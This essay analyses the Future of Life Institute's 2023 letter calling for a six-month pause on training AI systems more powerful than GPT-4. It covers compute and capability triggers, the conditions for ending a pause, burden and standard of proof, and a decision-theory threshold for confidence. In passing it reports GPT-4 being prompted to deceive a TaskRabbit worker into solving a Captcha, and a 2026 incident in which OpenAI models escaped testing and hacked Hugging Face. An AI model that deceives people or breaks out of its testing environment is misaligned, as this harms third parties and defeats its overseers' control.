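# The 2023 six-month AI pause letter: its conditions, its burden of proof and the strength of its precaution

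## What the letter asked for, and the terms needed to judge it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its central request was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months. The institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that tries to steer new technologies away from very large risks. GPT-4, released about a week before the letter, was then OpenAI's newest large language model (a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and can then write text and computer code).

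Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-governmental organisations that work on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign it.

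The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, as did three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes nobody who ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the three laboratories it names in its FAQ.

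*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the letter's launch in Fortune on 29 March. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures. The institute put the number at more than 30,000 in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and the counter on its web page for the letter later stood at 31,810. The early list was unreliable because somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and pranksters added people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a much higher figure, over 50,000 in less than two months, but it cites no source, and the institute's own counts are all far lower.

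Struckman and Kupiec give better evidence of what a signature meant. Both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. The sample is small and includes only signatories, so it cannot measure opinion in the field. But it counts against reading the letter's exact conditions, which came from the Future of Life Institute, as the settled view of thousands of experts.

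### The argument in order

The institute's letter starts with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could profoundly endanger society. It cites twelve books and papers in support, along with press interviews in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had voiced worries. The support is uneven. One of the twelve is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and its lead author, the linguist Emily Bender, objected at once. In remarks that Kahn quotes, Bender wrote that the risks had never been about "too powerful A.I." but about problems such as the concentration of power in human hands and damage to the information ecosystem. A reader can accept the paper in full and still doubt that a model's power is what should be limited.

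The Future of Life Institute wrote that advanced AI should be planned for "with commensurate care and resources", a phrase from the Asilomar AI Principles, an earlier list of principles for the field. Instead, it saw laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter has no footnote for the race, though evidence of one was easy to find. Struckman and Kupiec quote Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announcing that "a race starts today" at the launch of a search engine with a built-in chatbot, and they describe a "Code Red" at Google that brought faster reviews of new products. Calling the race "out of control" is a further judgement. In its FAQ, the institute guessed that the companies would themselves like a pause but that each feared falling behind, so a public commitment by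 all of them would relieve the pressure on each.

The letter then asks four questions: whether to let machines fill information channels with propaganda and untruth, whether to automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. These are very different harms. People could picture machine-made propaganda with software already on sale, while the nonhuman minds depended on machines that nobody had built. The institute did not rank the harms or attach probabilities to them. It concluded that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is a political argument about who has the right to decide and would hold even if the technology turned out to be safe.

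The institute's main condition was that nobody should develop powerful AI systems until people can be "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". It wanted this confidence to be well justified, and greater for systems with larger potential effects. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) gives one reason for requiring confidence beforehand. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, explained there that the 2023 letter spoke of "giant AI experiments" because the engineers do not know in advance what abilities or dangers the next generation of systems will have.

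The institute supported its timing by quoting OpenAI's own statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now."

The request itself appears only after all this. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and should include "all key actors". Kahn noticed on the day of the report that the text lacked both a method of verification and a definition of "power". The institute soon tried to define power by the amount of computation in a training run. The letter's next sentence says that if the laboratories could not bring about a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

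The letter also calls on the laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write and implement shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. Systems that follow the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter wants research to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and interpretable, among other qualities.

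In parallel, developers were to help policymakers build a system of governance much faster than before. The institute listed seven parts as a minimum:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- ways to tell real content from synthetic content and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
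- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

This programme would take years. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that it would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". At the press conference after the launch, Bengio warned that six months would not be enough for society to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023).

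At the end of the letter, the institute argued that society had halted other potentially catastrophic technologies. It named human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new and sometimes more dangerous properties. In the FAQ it added recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genetic material from different organisms. Scientists stopped some of those experiments in the 1970s, then met at Asilomar in 1975 and drew up rules for continuing safely.

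### What the pause left alone

The institute did not ask for a stop to all AI research. The letter describes the pause as "merely a stepping back" from the race to ever-larger and less predictable models, and in the FAQ the institute ruled out a ban on all research and development or on the use of systems already on the market. It thought only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything the pause would cover. A hospital could have kept using GPT-4, OpenAI could have kept repairing and improving it, and a university group could have kept training a small model.

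Some early critics overlooked these limits. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the company Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea", partly because AI was already helping people in education, health care and food. The letter would have left those uses in place. The loss from a pause would have come from delays to better systems. Ng also doubted that anyone could carry out a pause without government enforcement, and the letter's narrow scope does not resolve that objection.

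### Four questions about any pause

Four details help show how mild or drastic a proposed pause is. The first is the trigger, the fact that brings a system under the pause, which in the letter is being more powerful than GPT-4. The second is the exit condition, which is what must be true before the work may resume. The third is who has to prove what, and how convincingly. The fourth is who enforces the pause. The laboratories could do it by agreement among themselves, or public authorities could impose a temporary halt, called a moratorium.

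The question about proof needs three more terms, which United States law on drugs and food can illustrate. With rare exceptions, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and to get approval the company must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Food products need no such approval, so a bakery can start selling a new biscuit immediately, as long as it uses permitted ingredients, and can keep selling it unless someone finds that it does harm.

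The default is what happens while the matter is unsettled. A new drug stays off the market by default, while a biscuit can stay on sale. The burden of proof falls on whoever must supply the evidence and so loses if there isn't enough. That is the company in the case of the drug, and whoever wants the biscuit off the shelves, usually a public authority, in the other case. For AI training, the default could be either that training continues or that it stops.

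The standard of proof is how much evidence is enough. An FDA approval means that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use, which falls far short of proof that it can never hurt anyone. The standard can differ even when the burden falls on the same party. Makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as mechanical heart valves, must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that their products are safe and effective. Makers of moderate-risk devices face a lower standard and need only show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Criminal courts require more than either, proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the phrase the institute used for its safety protocols.

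People often confuse the burden of proof with the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a common misconception that putting the burden on the proponent of an activity means demanding absolute certainty of safety. The proponent has to meet some threshold of proof, and the effect of the burden depends on where that threshold is set. The same article gives a practical reason to care who bears the burden. A company that must show its product is safe has an incentive to study it, whereas a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to study it.

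European rules divide in much the same way. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes how lawmakers treat drugs, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. Where no prior approval is required, users, consumer groups or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to shift the burden of proof to producers case by case but declined to make that a general rule.

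### The usual examples of weak and strong precaution

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible serious harm before science has established it. Many such rules exist, and they differ a good deal in strength. Two environmental texts are the standard examples.

The weaker one is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not excuse delay in taking cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This is weak precaution, meaning that uncertainty about a harm is no reason to put off protection. The principle leaves open who must prove what, and a government can decline to act on grounds of cost without breaking it.

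The stronger text came from a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened in January 1998 at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters. The 32 participants, including scientists, lawyers and activists, thought that existing regulation gave new products the benefit of the doubt. In their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even where science has not fully confirmed every link between cause and effect. Unlike the Rio text, the statement also holds that the burden of proof should lie with "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". In its strong form, precaution means that an activity which may cause serious harm must stop until its proponent shows that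 it is acceptably safe. The Wingspread participants did not specify how much evidence that would take.

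## March 2023: the trigger, systems "more powerful than GPT-4"

The Future of Life Institute's letter applied the pause to training a system, not to releasing it. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and it comes before release. A company that had already trained a model stronger than GPT-4 could therefore have started selling it during the pause, but would have had to wait to train another, even purely for research.

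There are good reasons to step in that early. Once a trained model exists, its maker's staff can use it, thieves can copy it, and it may do damage while engineers are still testing it. The last of these was speculation in 2023, but it had happened by August 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model does not cover accidents in testing.

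The threshold was relative to one company's product. Google or Anthropic could still have trained systems up to GPT-4's standard. The pause would have applied to any system above it, and nobody had to show that the particular system was dangerous or even suspicious. New drugs likewise need approval whether or not anyone suspects them of doing harm.

The Future of Life Institute never defined "powerful". The word could refer to what a system can do, its size, or the resources that went into it, and the institute's texts use all three senses. The letter warns of "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, says the pause covers "models larger than GPT-4". An April policy brief from the institute, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), describes the target as "the riskiest and most resource-intensive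 AI experiments".

Whether "powerful" means large or capable matters even for GPT-4. If OpenAI had spent the pause making GPT-4 more accurate through further training, as the institute wanted, the model would have been no larger but arguably more capable than the March 2023 version. The letter permits that work if "powerful" means large, but may forbid it if the word means capable.

### Computation as a stand-in for power

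In the FAQ, the institute responded to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It said that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run "a good proxy for how powerful it is", and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not name. The April brief also argued that governments can monitor computation more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because they can measure it and the supply chain for advanced AI is highly centralised.

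The brief also gave some support to the institute's claim that the pause concerned very few actors. It cited Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI models. He estimated that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as Google's Minerva, the next closest model, and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. With the next model that far behind, few companies can have been about to start training a more powerful system than GPT-4 in the spring of 2023.

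Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations. When a developer does not publish the figure, outsiders have two main ways to work it out, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. The first starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and by their top speed, then corrects for the fact that chips in a large training run typically manage only 30 to 50 per cent of that speed. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for instance, took about 2,500 days of work by a chip capable of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30 per cent of top speed, that gives:

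2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

The second way counts the operations from the design of the model. A language model contains a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and learns from text cut into small pieces, called tokens. To process one token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more:

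training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so training it on each token takes about 2.4 trillion operations. It was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Outsiders cannot apply either method properly to GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released the details. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on second-hand reports about the chips and how long they ran. The group's guide classes this figure as speculative, meaning that its 90 per cent confidence interval extends by a factor of about 31 in each direction, from roughly 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶.

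A rule against using "more computation than GPT-4" would have been awkward to follow, because only OpenAI knew how much GPT-4 had used. A competitor planning a large run could not have checked whether it would exceed that amount. A round number would have solved this problem, and legislators later chose round numbers.

### A compute trigger and a capability trigger

The main advantage of a compute trigger is that it can be applied before training starts. A developer has to reserve the chips in advance and knows roughly how long they will run, so it can estimate the total compute. An inspector can compare the plan with the size of the data centre. This suits the letter, which aimed to stop people from building systems they did not understand.

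A capability trigger directly measures what people are worried about, but developers have to build a model before anyone can test it. If new abilities are as unpredictable as Aguirre argued, nobody can tell beforehand which planned model will be more powerful than GPT-4. A developer could limit the overshoot, but not prevent it, by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping when it passed GPT-4.

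The tests are also imperfect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 standard tests into a single score for each of 179 models. They acknowledged that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and found that some companies' models did better at coding while others did better with images. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. But a trigger needs only a ranking, and most tests will agree on that when the gap between two models is wide. Close cases are harder to rank, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

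A compute threshold can err in both directions. It can cover large systems that have little to do with the letter's warnings, such as the video generators Sora and Veo 2, each of which Epoch AI thinks likely took more than 10²⁵ operations. It can also miss small but highly capable systems. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 2.16 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, against 1.60 for the original GPT-4, a difference they describe as half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Because o1-mini is small, Epoch AI believes it took less than 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold set at GPT-4's compute would probably have missed it, though one set at GPT-4's capability would have covered it.

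Much of that extra ability comes from a later stage of training. Developers first teach a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. They can change the second stage a great deal without changing the first. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of ability.

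A compute trigger must also specify which computation counts. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although Ho and colleagues score GPT-5's capability far higher, at 2.65 against 2.09. If the experiments before the final run are included, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5. If a trigger counted only the final run, a company could stay under the threshold by moving work into the preparation.

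Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is a possible compromise. Developers can follow it throughout a run, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November 2026 that laboratories base common limits partly on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

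### GPT-4's ability at a falling price

A fixed compute line also weakens as algorithms improve, which people in the field knew well before the letter. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019, matching the 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet took 44 times less computation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged the trend in its April brief, writing that better algorithms would reduce the resources required. It expected the most powerful systems to remain too expensive for all but the richest developers, which is true but does not solve the problem for a line that stays at GPT-4.

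Ho and colleagues estimated the trend for recent language models with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much the score gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same C with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The researchers got an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

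If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls sixfold each year, it falls 216-fold in three years, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to about 10²³. A developer could then match GPT-4 with less than half a per cent of the compute that a GPT-4-sized threshold allows, and the compute rule would not cover the training run.

Ho and colleagues stress that the sixfold figure is uncertain. Results from their three model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and they had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a lower estimate of threefold a year. The table applies each rate for three years.

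| Yearly saving in compute | Basis for the rate | Compute for GPT-4's ability after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ho and colleagues, low end | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | *International AI Safety Report* | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 9.7 × 10²² |
| 50 times | Ho and colleagues, high end | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |

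More efficient algorithms also let developers build more capable models without exceeding a compute limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add about 0.3 points a year to the score even when compute stays the same. Three years of that would take a model with GPT-4's compute from 1.60 to about 2.5, which is where they place o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of early 2025. A pause might have slowed this progress, since some of it comes from experiments on large models. Even so, a fixed compute limit would have allowed much of the progress the letter was meant to hold back.

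The problem is much smaller over six months. Even at the sixfold rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4's ability would fall by a factor of only about 2.4, far less than the uncertainty about GPT-4's own training compute. Compute was a tolerable proxy for ability during the shortest pause the letter allowed, but a poor one over the years its full programme would have taken. A longer pause would have required repeatedly lowering the compute threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise notes that, to detect training to a given level of ability, monitors must watch more and more computing power over time or watch a great deal from the beginning.

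### The lines that governments drew

Governments adopted the proxy anyway. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a potential "systemic risk" when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, also uses 10²⁶ and counts the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These thresholds trigger duties to report and manage risks, but no general halt to training. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the European threshold but only about a fifth of the American one.

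Developers soon passed GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, is the first model on Epoch AI's list that clearly used more compute, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is the earliest model to outscore GPT-4 among the examples that Ho and colleagues give, and it did so narrowly. Both came out after the letter's six months had ended in September 2023, although Google was very probably training Gemini before then.

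By about mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models with training compute of at least 10²⁵ operations. Fourteen have estimates above GPT-4's, including one that was still in training. Another eight have no numerical estimate, so the true number is probably higher. The fourteen come from only seven developers: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. But the computing capacity needed to train a model on GPT-4's scale has become less scarce. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 one site could complete more than twenty such runs in a month.

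These numbers should be read with some caution, because the estimates often depend on capability, which compute is supposed to indicate. Where a developer keeps its figures secret, Epoch AI may infer the compute from test scores, and its inferences are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. When it tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10²⁴ is below it. A regulator who had to estimate compute this way would in effect be using a capability trigger. Legal thresholds depend on developers reporting the compute they used.

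For some time the main worry about compute thresholds was that they would soon cover too many models. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would then have to supervise that many models or raise the threshold.

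Kaplan's post of December 2026 points to the opposite problem. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set performance records, used under 10²⁶ operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, which is a fair reading. The models under 10²⁶ operations might also still have met the letter's trigger, since they could have used more than GPT-4 did. But the statement shows that a developer can advance the state of the art without reaching the American threshold.

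### Stopping where the evidence runs out

GPT-4 gave little evidence that the next model would be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ listed three examples of harm or possible harm, and only one concerned GPT-4. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could instead design new biochemical weapons. A person had died by suicide after conversations with what the institute called a "GPT clone". In the third example, OpenAI reported in its safety documentation that GPT-4 could be prompted to trick a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. This was an early sign of useful deception, but the direct harm was trivial.

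The other two cases are more serious, but neither involved a system more powerful than GPT-4. They are evidence that modestly powerful AI can do harm, which is a reason to regulate existing products but little help in deciding where to halt training.

The case for drawing the line at GPT-4 rested on ignorance about what came next. If AI systems become catastrophically dangerous at some unknown level of ability, it makes sense to stop at the frontier, because people have observed the existing systems in use but nothing more powerful. Training GPT-4 had taken about seventy times as much computation as training GPT-3, so another step of that size could have led far beyond anything people had observed. Stopping there also limited the disruption, because nobody would have had to switch off a product already in use.

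This argument has two weak points. GPT-4 had been in public use for only about a week, so there was very little experience with it, and someone who took the reasoning strictly might have drawn the line lower, at a model with a longer record. The more serious problem is that "Stop at the most powerful system we have" would have been equally good advice in 2020, when that system was GPT-3, and would be equally good advice in December 2026. Explaining why the pause should begin in March 2023 requires some estimate of how likely the next step was to reach the danger point, and of what people would lose by not taking it. The institute's case for its timing included neither estimate.

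Later events count somewhat against drawing the line at GPT-4. Developers have gone far beyond it without the catastrophe that the letter warned of. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), which discusses the Hugging Face incident, appeared more than three years after the letter. If there is a danger point, it was evidently not just above GPT-4. Nobody could have known that in March 2023, and a good outcome does not prove that the risk was worth taking. But it does suggest that a line some way above GPT-4 would have done as well, if anyone had been able to say how far.

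A shorter pause in frontier development is easier to justify. Six months is a modest delay in exchange for time to take stock before a large step, even if the step turns out to have been safe. But the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, which set no upper limit on the delay.

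## March 2023: what would have allowed training to resume

The letter contains three possible conditions for ending the pause. The first is time, since training was to stop for "at least 6 months". The second is confidence. The Future of Life Institute wrote that people should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The third is the shared safety protocols, which were meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute did not explain which of these would end the pause, or whether all three were required.

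Suppose the laboratories had stopped training in March 2023 and had only a rough draft of the protocols by late September. If the pause ended automatically after six months, they could have resumed that week. If they first had to finish the protocols, or be confident in the next system, they might have waited for years.

### Six months, or until it is safe

On the simplest reading, training could have resumed once six months had passed, with no other condition, and the Future of Life Institute often wrote as if this were so. Its FAQ asks for a pause "for 6 months", omitting the letter's "at least". When people worried that other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that, which is reassuring only if the pause would end after about six months. In September 2023 it published a press release headed "As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires", which implies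 that the request had an end date.

The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so six months was the minimum. It introduced the pause with the word "Therefore", shortly after saying that nobody should develop powerful AI systems without first being confident of good effects and manageable risks. If the laboratories could have resumed training on a fixed date, knowing no more than they did in March, that principle would have had no bearing on when the pause ended.

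The institute's principle about confidence looks more like a permanent rule for the industry than a condition for ending this pause. It covers powerful AI systems in general and does not mention GPT-4 or a pause. If confidence alone were enough to resume training, the six months would have no purpose. Everybody might become confident after six weeks and resume in May, which "at least 6 months" rules out. But the institute did write "only once", so developers who still lacked confidence in September would have had to keep waiting.

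The letter as a whole makes most sense if six months is a minimum and training resumes after that once the protocols are ready. The minimum would keep the laboratories from rushing out a token document, and the protocols would provide the confidence the letter requires. The letter says the laboratories and independent experts "should use this pause" to develop and implement the protocols, but it doesn't say what happens if they don't finish. This reading therefore has to assume that the pause would continue until they do.

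The FAQ said the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but it was referring to the wider programme of regulators, liability rules and other measures, which the letter asked for "in parallel" with the protocols. The institute could consistently have expected the protocols in September and the rest later, so the admission doesn't settle whether the pause was meant to end after six months. But on the FAQ's estimate, the pause could not both last about six months and continue until the whole programme was in place. If confidence in the next system depended on having working regulators and auditors, six months would not have been enough for that either.

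The institute's leaders were clearer by the autumn. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, compared AI companies with drug companies in Albergotti's (2023) interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, and argued that companies that needed longer to demonstrate safety would have to wait longer. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* reports that he similarly told the Guardian that work on stronger models should stop until they can meet agreed safety standards.

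The bluntest version of the letter's condition came in an online argument in October 2023. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, evhub (2023), an Anthropic researcher, complained that calls for a pause were vague, and argued that anyone who wanted one presumably had a condition for ending it in mind and should campaign for that condition. A user called aaguirre, presumably Anthony Aguirre, replied that a pause should stay in place until there was an "affirmative demonstration that the risk is lifted". He added that nobody should presume the pause would be temporary, because people might never learn how to make the next systems safe, and said that this was "what the FLI pause letter asks for".

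These statements are good evidence of what two of the institute's leaders wanted by then, but weaker evidence of what some 30,000 signatories supported, since they signed a letter with "6 months" in it and no mention of a possibly indefinite stop. Tegmark also told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, which may help explain why nobody had worked out how it would end.

### Positive effects, manageable risks, reasonable doubt

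A system can be safe without having positive effects. For example, a model might never help anyone build a weapon, deceive its users or resist being switched off, but still do most office work for a tenth of the price. The institute might well have counted this as a bad outcome, since it had asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". Engineers could not test for that outcome in a laboratory, because it depends on tax policy, employment law and what companies choose to do with the model.

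Judging whether a system's effects are "positive" also requires a way to weigh benefits to customers against harms to clerks. The FDA has an easier job because it weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for an intended use. A general-purpose language model has thousands of uses, many of which its maker never thought of.

The condition on risk is milder, because people can manage a risk without eliminating it. Blood thinners, for example, sometimes cause dangerous bleeding, and doctors manage this by adjusting the dose and watching the patient. So the institute was not asking for zero risk. How much risk it would have accepted is unclear, though "manageable" presumably excludes disasters that nobody could recover from, unless they are extremely unlikely.

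Both requirements concern the future effects of systems that did not yet exist. If the institute was right that even the makers of existing systems could not predict how those systems would behave, nobody could have had well-justified confidence in a stronger system until the science of predicting AI behaviour had improved a good deal. Such an advance isn't impossible, but the end of the pause would have depended on it, and nobody could have said when it would come.

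The phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" has a footnote that begins "Ample legal precedent exists" and gives one example, the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which require that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". Ministers adopted the principles in May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They are weak legal precedent because, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) noted at the time, OECD principles are not legally binding.

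The footnote also confuses reasonable doubt, which is a standard of proof, with unreasonable risk, which concerns how much danger is acceptable. Cars kill people every day, and governments still let manufacturers sell them because they consider the risk reasonable. No manufacturer could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a car will never hurt anyone, but it might well prove to that standard that the brakes work and that the car is no more dangerous than others on the road.

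A sensible reading of the letter may be that the protocols should establish, beyond a reasonable doubt, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Developers could conceivably meet that standard. But only the part about unreasonable risk comes from the OECD, and the institute itself added the demanding standard of proof.

The OECD has not settled what counts as an unreasonable risk for AI, either. According to its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, consumer protection law and similar rules already identify unreasonable safety risks, and governments must determine how far those rules apply to AI systems. In 2024 ministers revised the principle to call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. There would be little need for this if developers could remove all reasonable doubt beforehand.

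It is also unclear who would have decided that the conditions were met. Powerful systems had to wait until "we are confident", and "we" could mean the signatories, AI researchers, governments or the public. Independent experts were to audit and oversee the protocols, but the letter gave nobody the job of announcing that training could restart. The simplest reading, that the pause ended after a fixed time, has the real advantage of not requiring anyone to make that decision. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence was a little more specific, requiring broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in before anyone lifted the ban it proposed.

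### How much confidence is enough

The institute wanted confidence to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects" but gave no numbers. A short calculation from decision theory shows when such a rule makes sense.

Let p be the probability that a planned system is safe, L the loss if people go ahead and it turns out to be harmful, and D the loss from delaying it if it is safe. L and D can be measured in lives, money or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. Assume for now that waiting avoids the harm completely.

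Expected loss from going ahead = (1 − p) × L

Expected loss from waiting = p × D

Going ahead is the better choice when (1 − p) × L is smaller than p × D. Rearranging gives:

p > L / (L + D)

If a delay would cause a loss of 1 and a harmful system a loss of 9, people should go ahead once they are more than 90 per cent confident that the system is safe. If a harmful system would cause a loss of 9,999, they should accept no more than one chance in 10,000 of being wrong. The last two rows of the table show the effect of a larger loss from delay as well.

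| Loss from a harmful system (L) | Cost of delaying a safe one (D) | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 9,999 | 1 | 99.99% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The required confidence depends only on the ratio of L to D. If one system's potential harms and benefits are both a thousand times another's, it needs no more confidence. This is a problem for the institute's wording, because "potential effects" include good ones. A model that could help design a biological weapon might also help design vaccines, and delaying it would harm the people who would have received them. The required confidence should rise only if the potential harm from a system grows faster than the harm from delaying it.

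There is a decent argument that it does for a short pause. D is the loss from a delay, which is usually much smaller than the technology's whole value. If the next model would have brought great benefits, it can still bring them six months later, although some people will have died or gone without in the meantime. Losing control of civilisation, which the institute also worried about, would be permanent.

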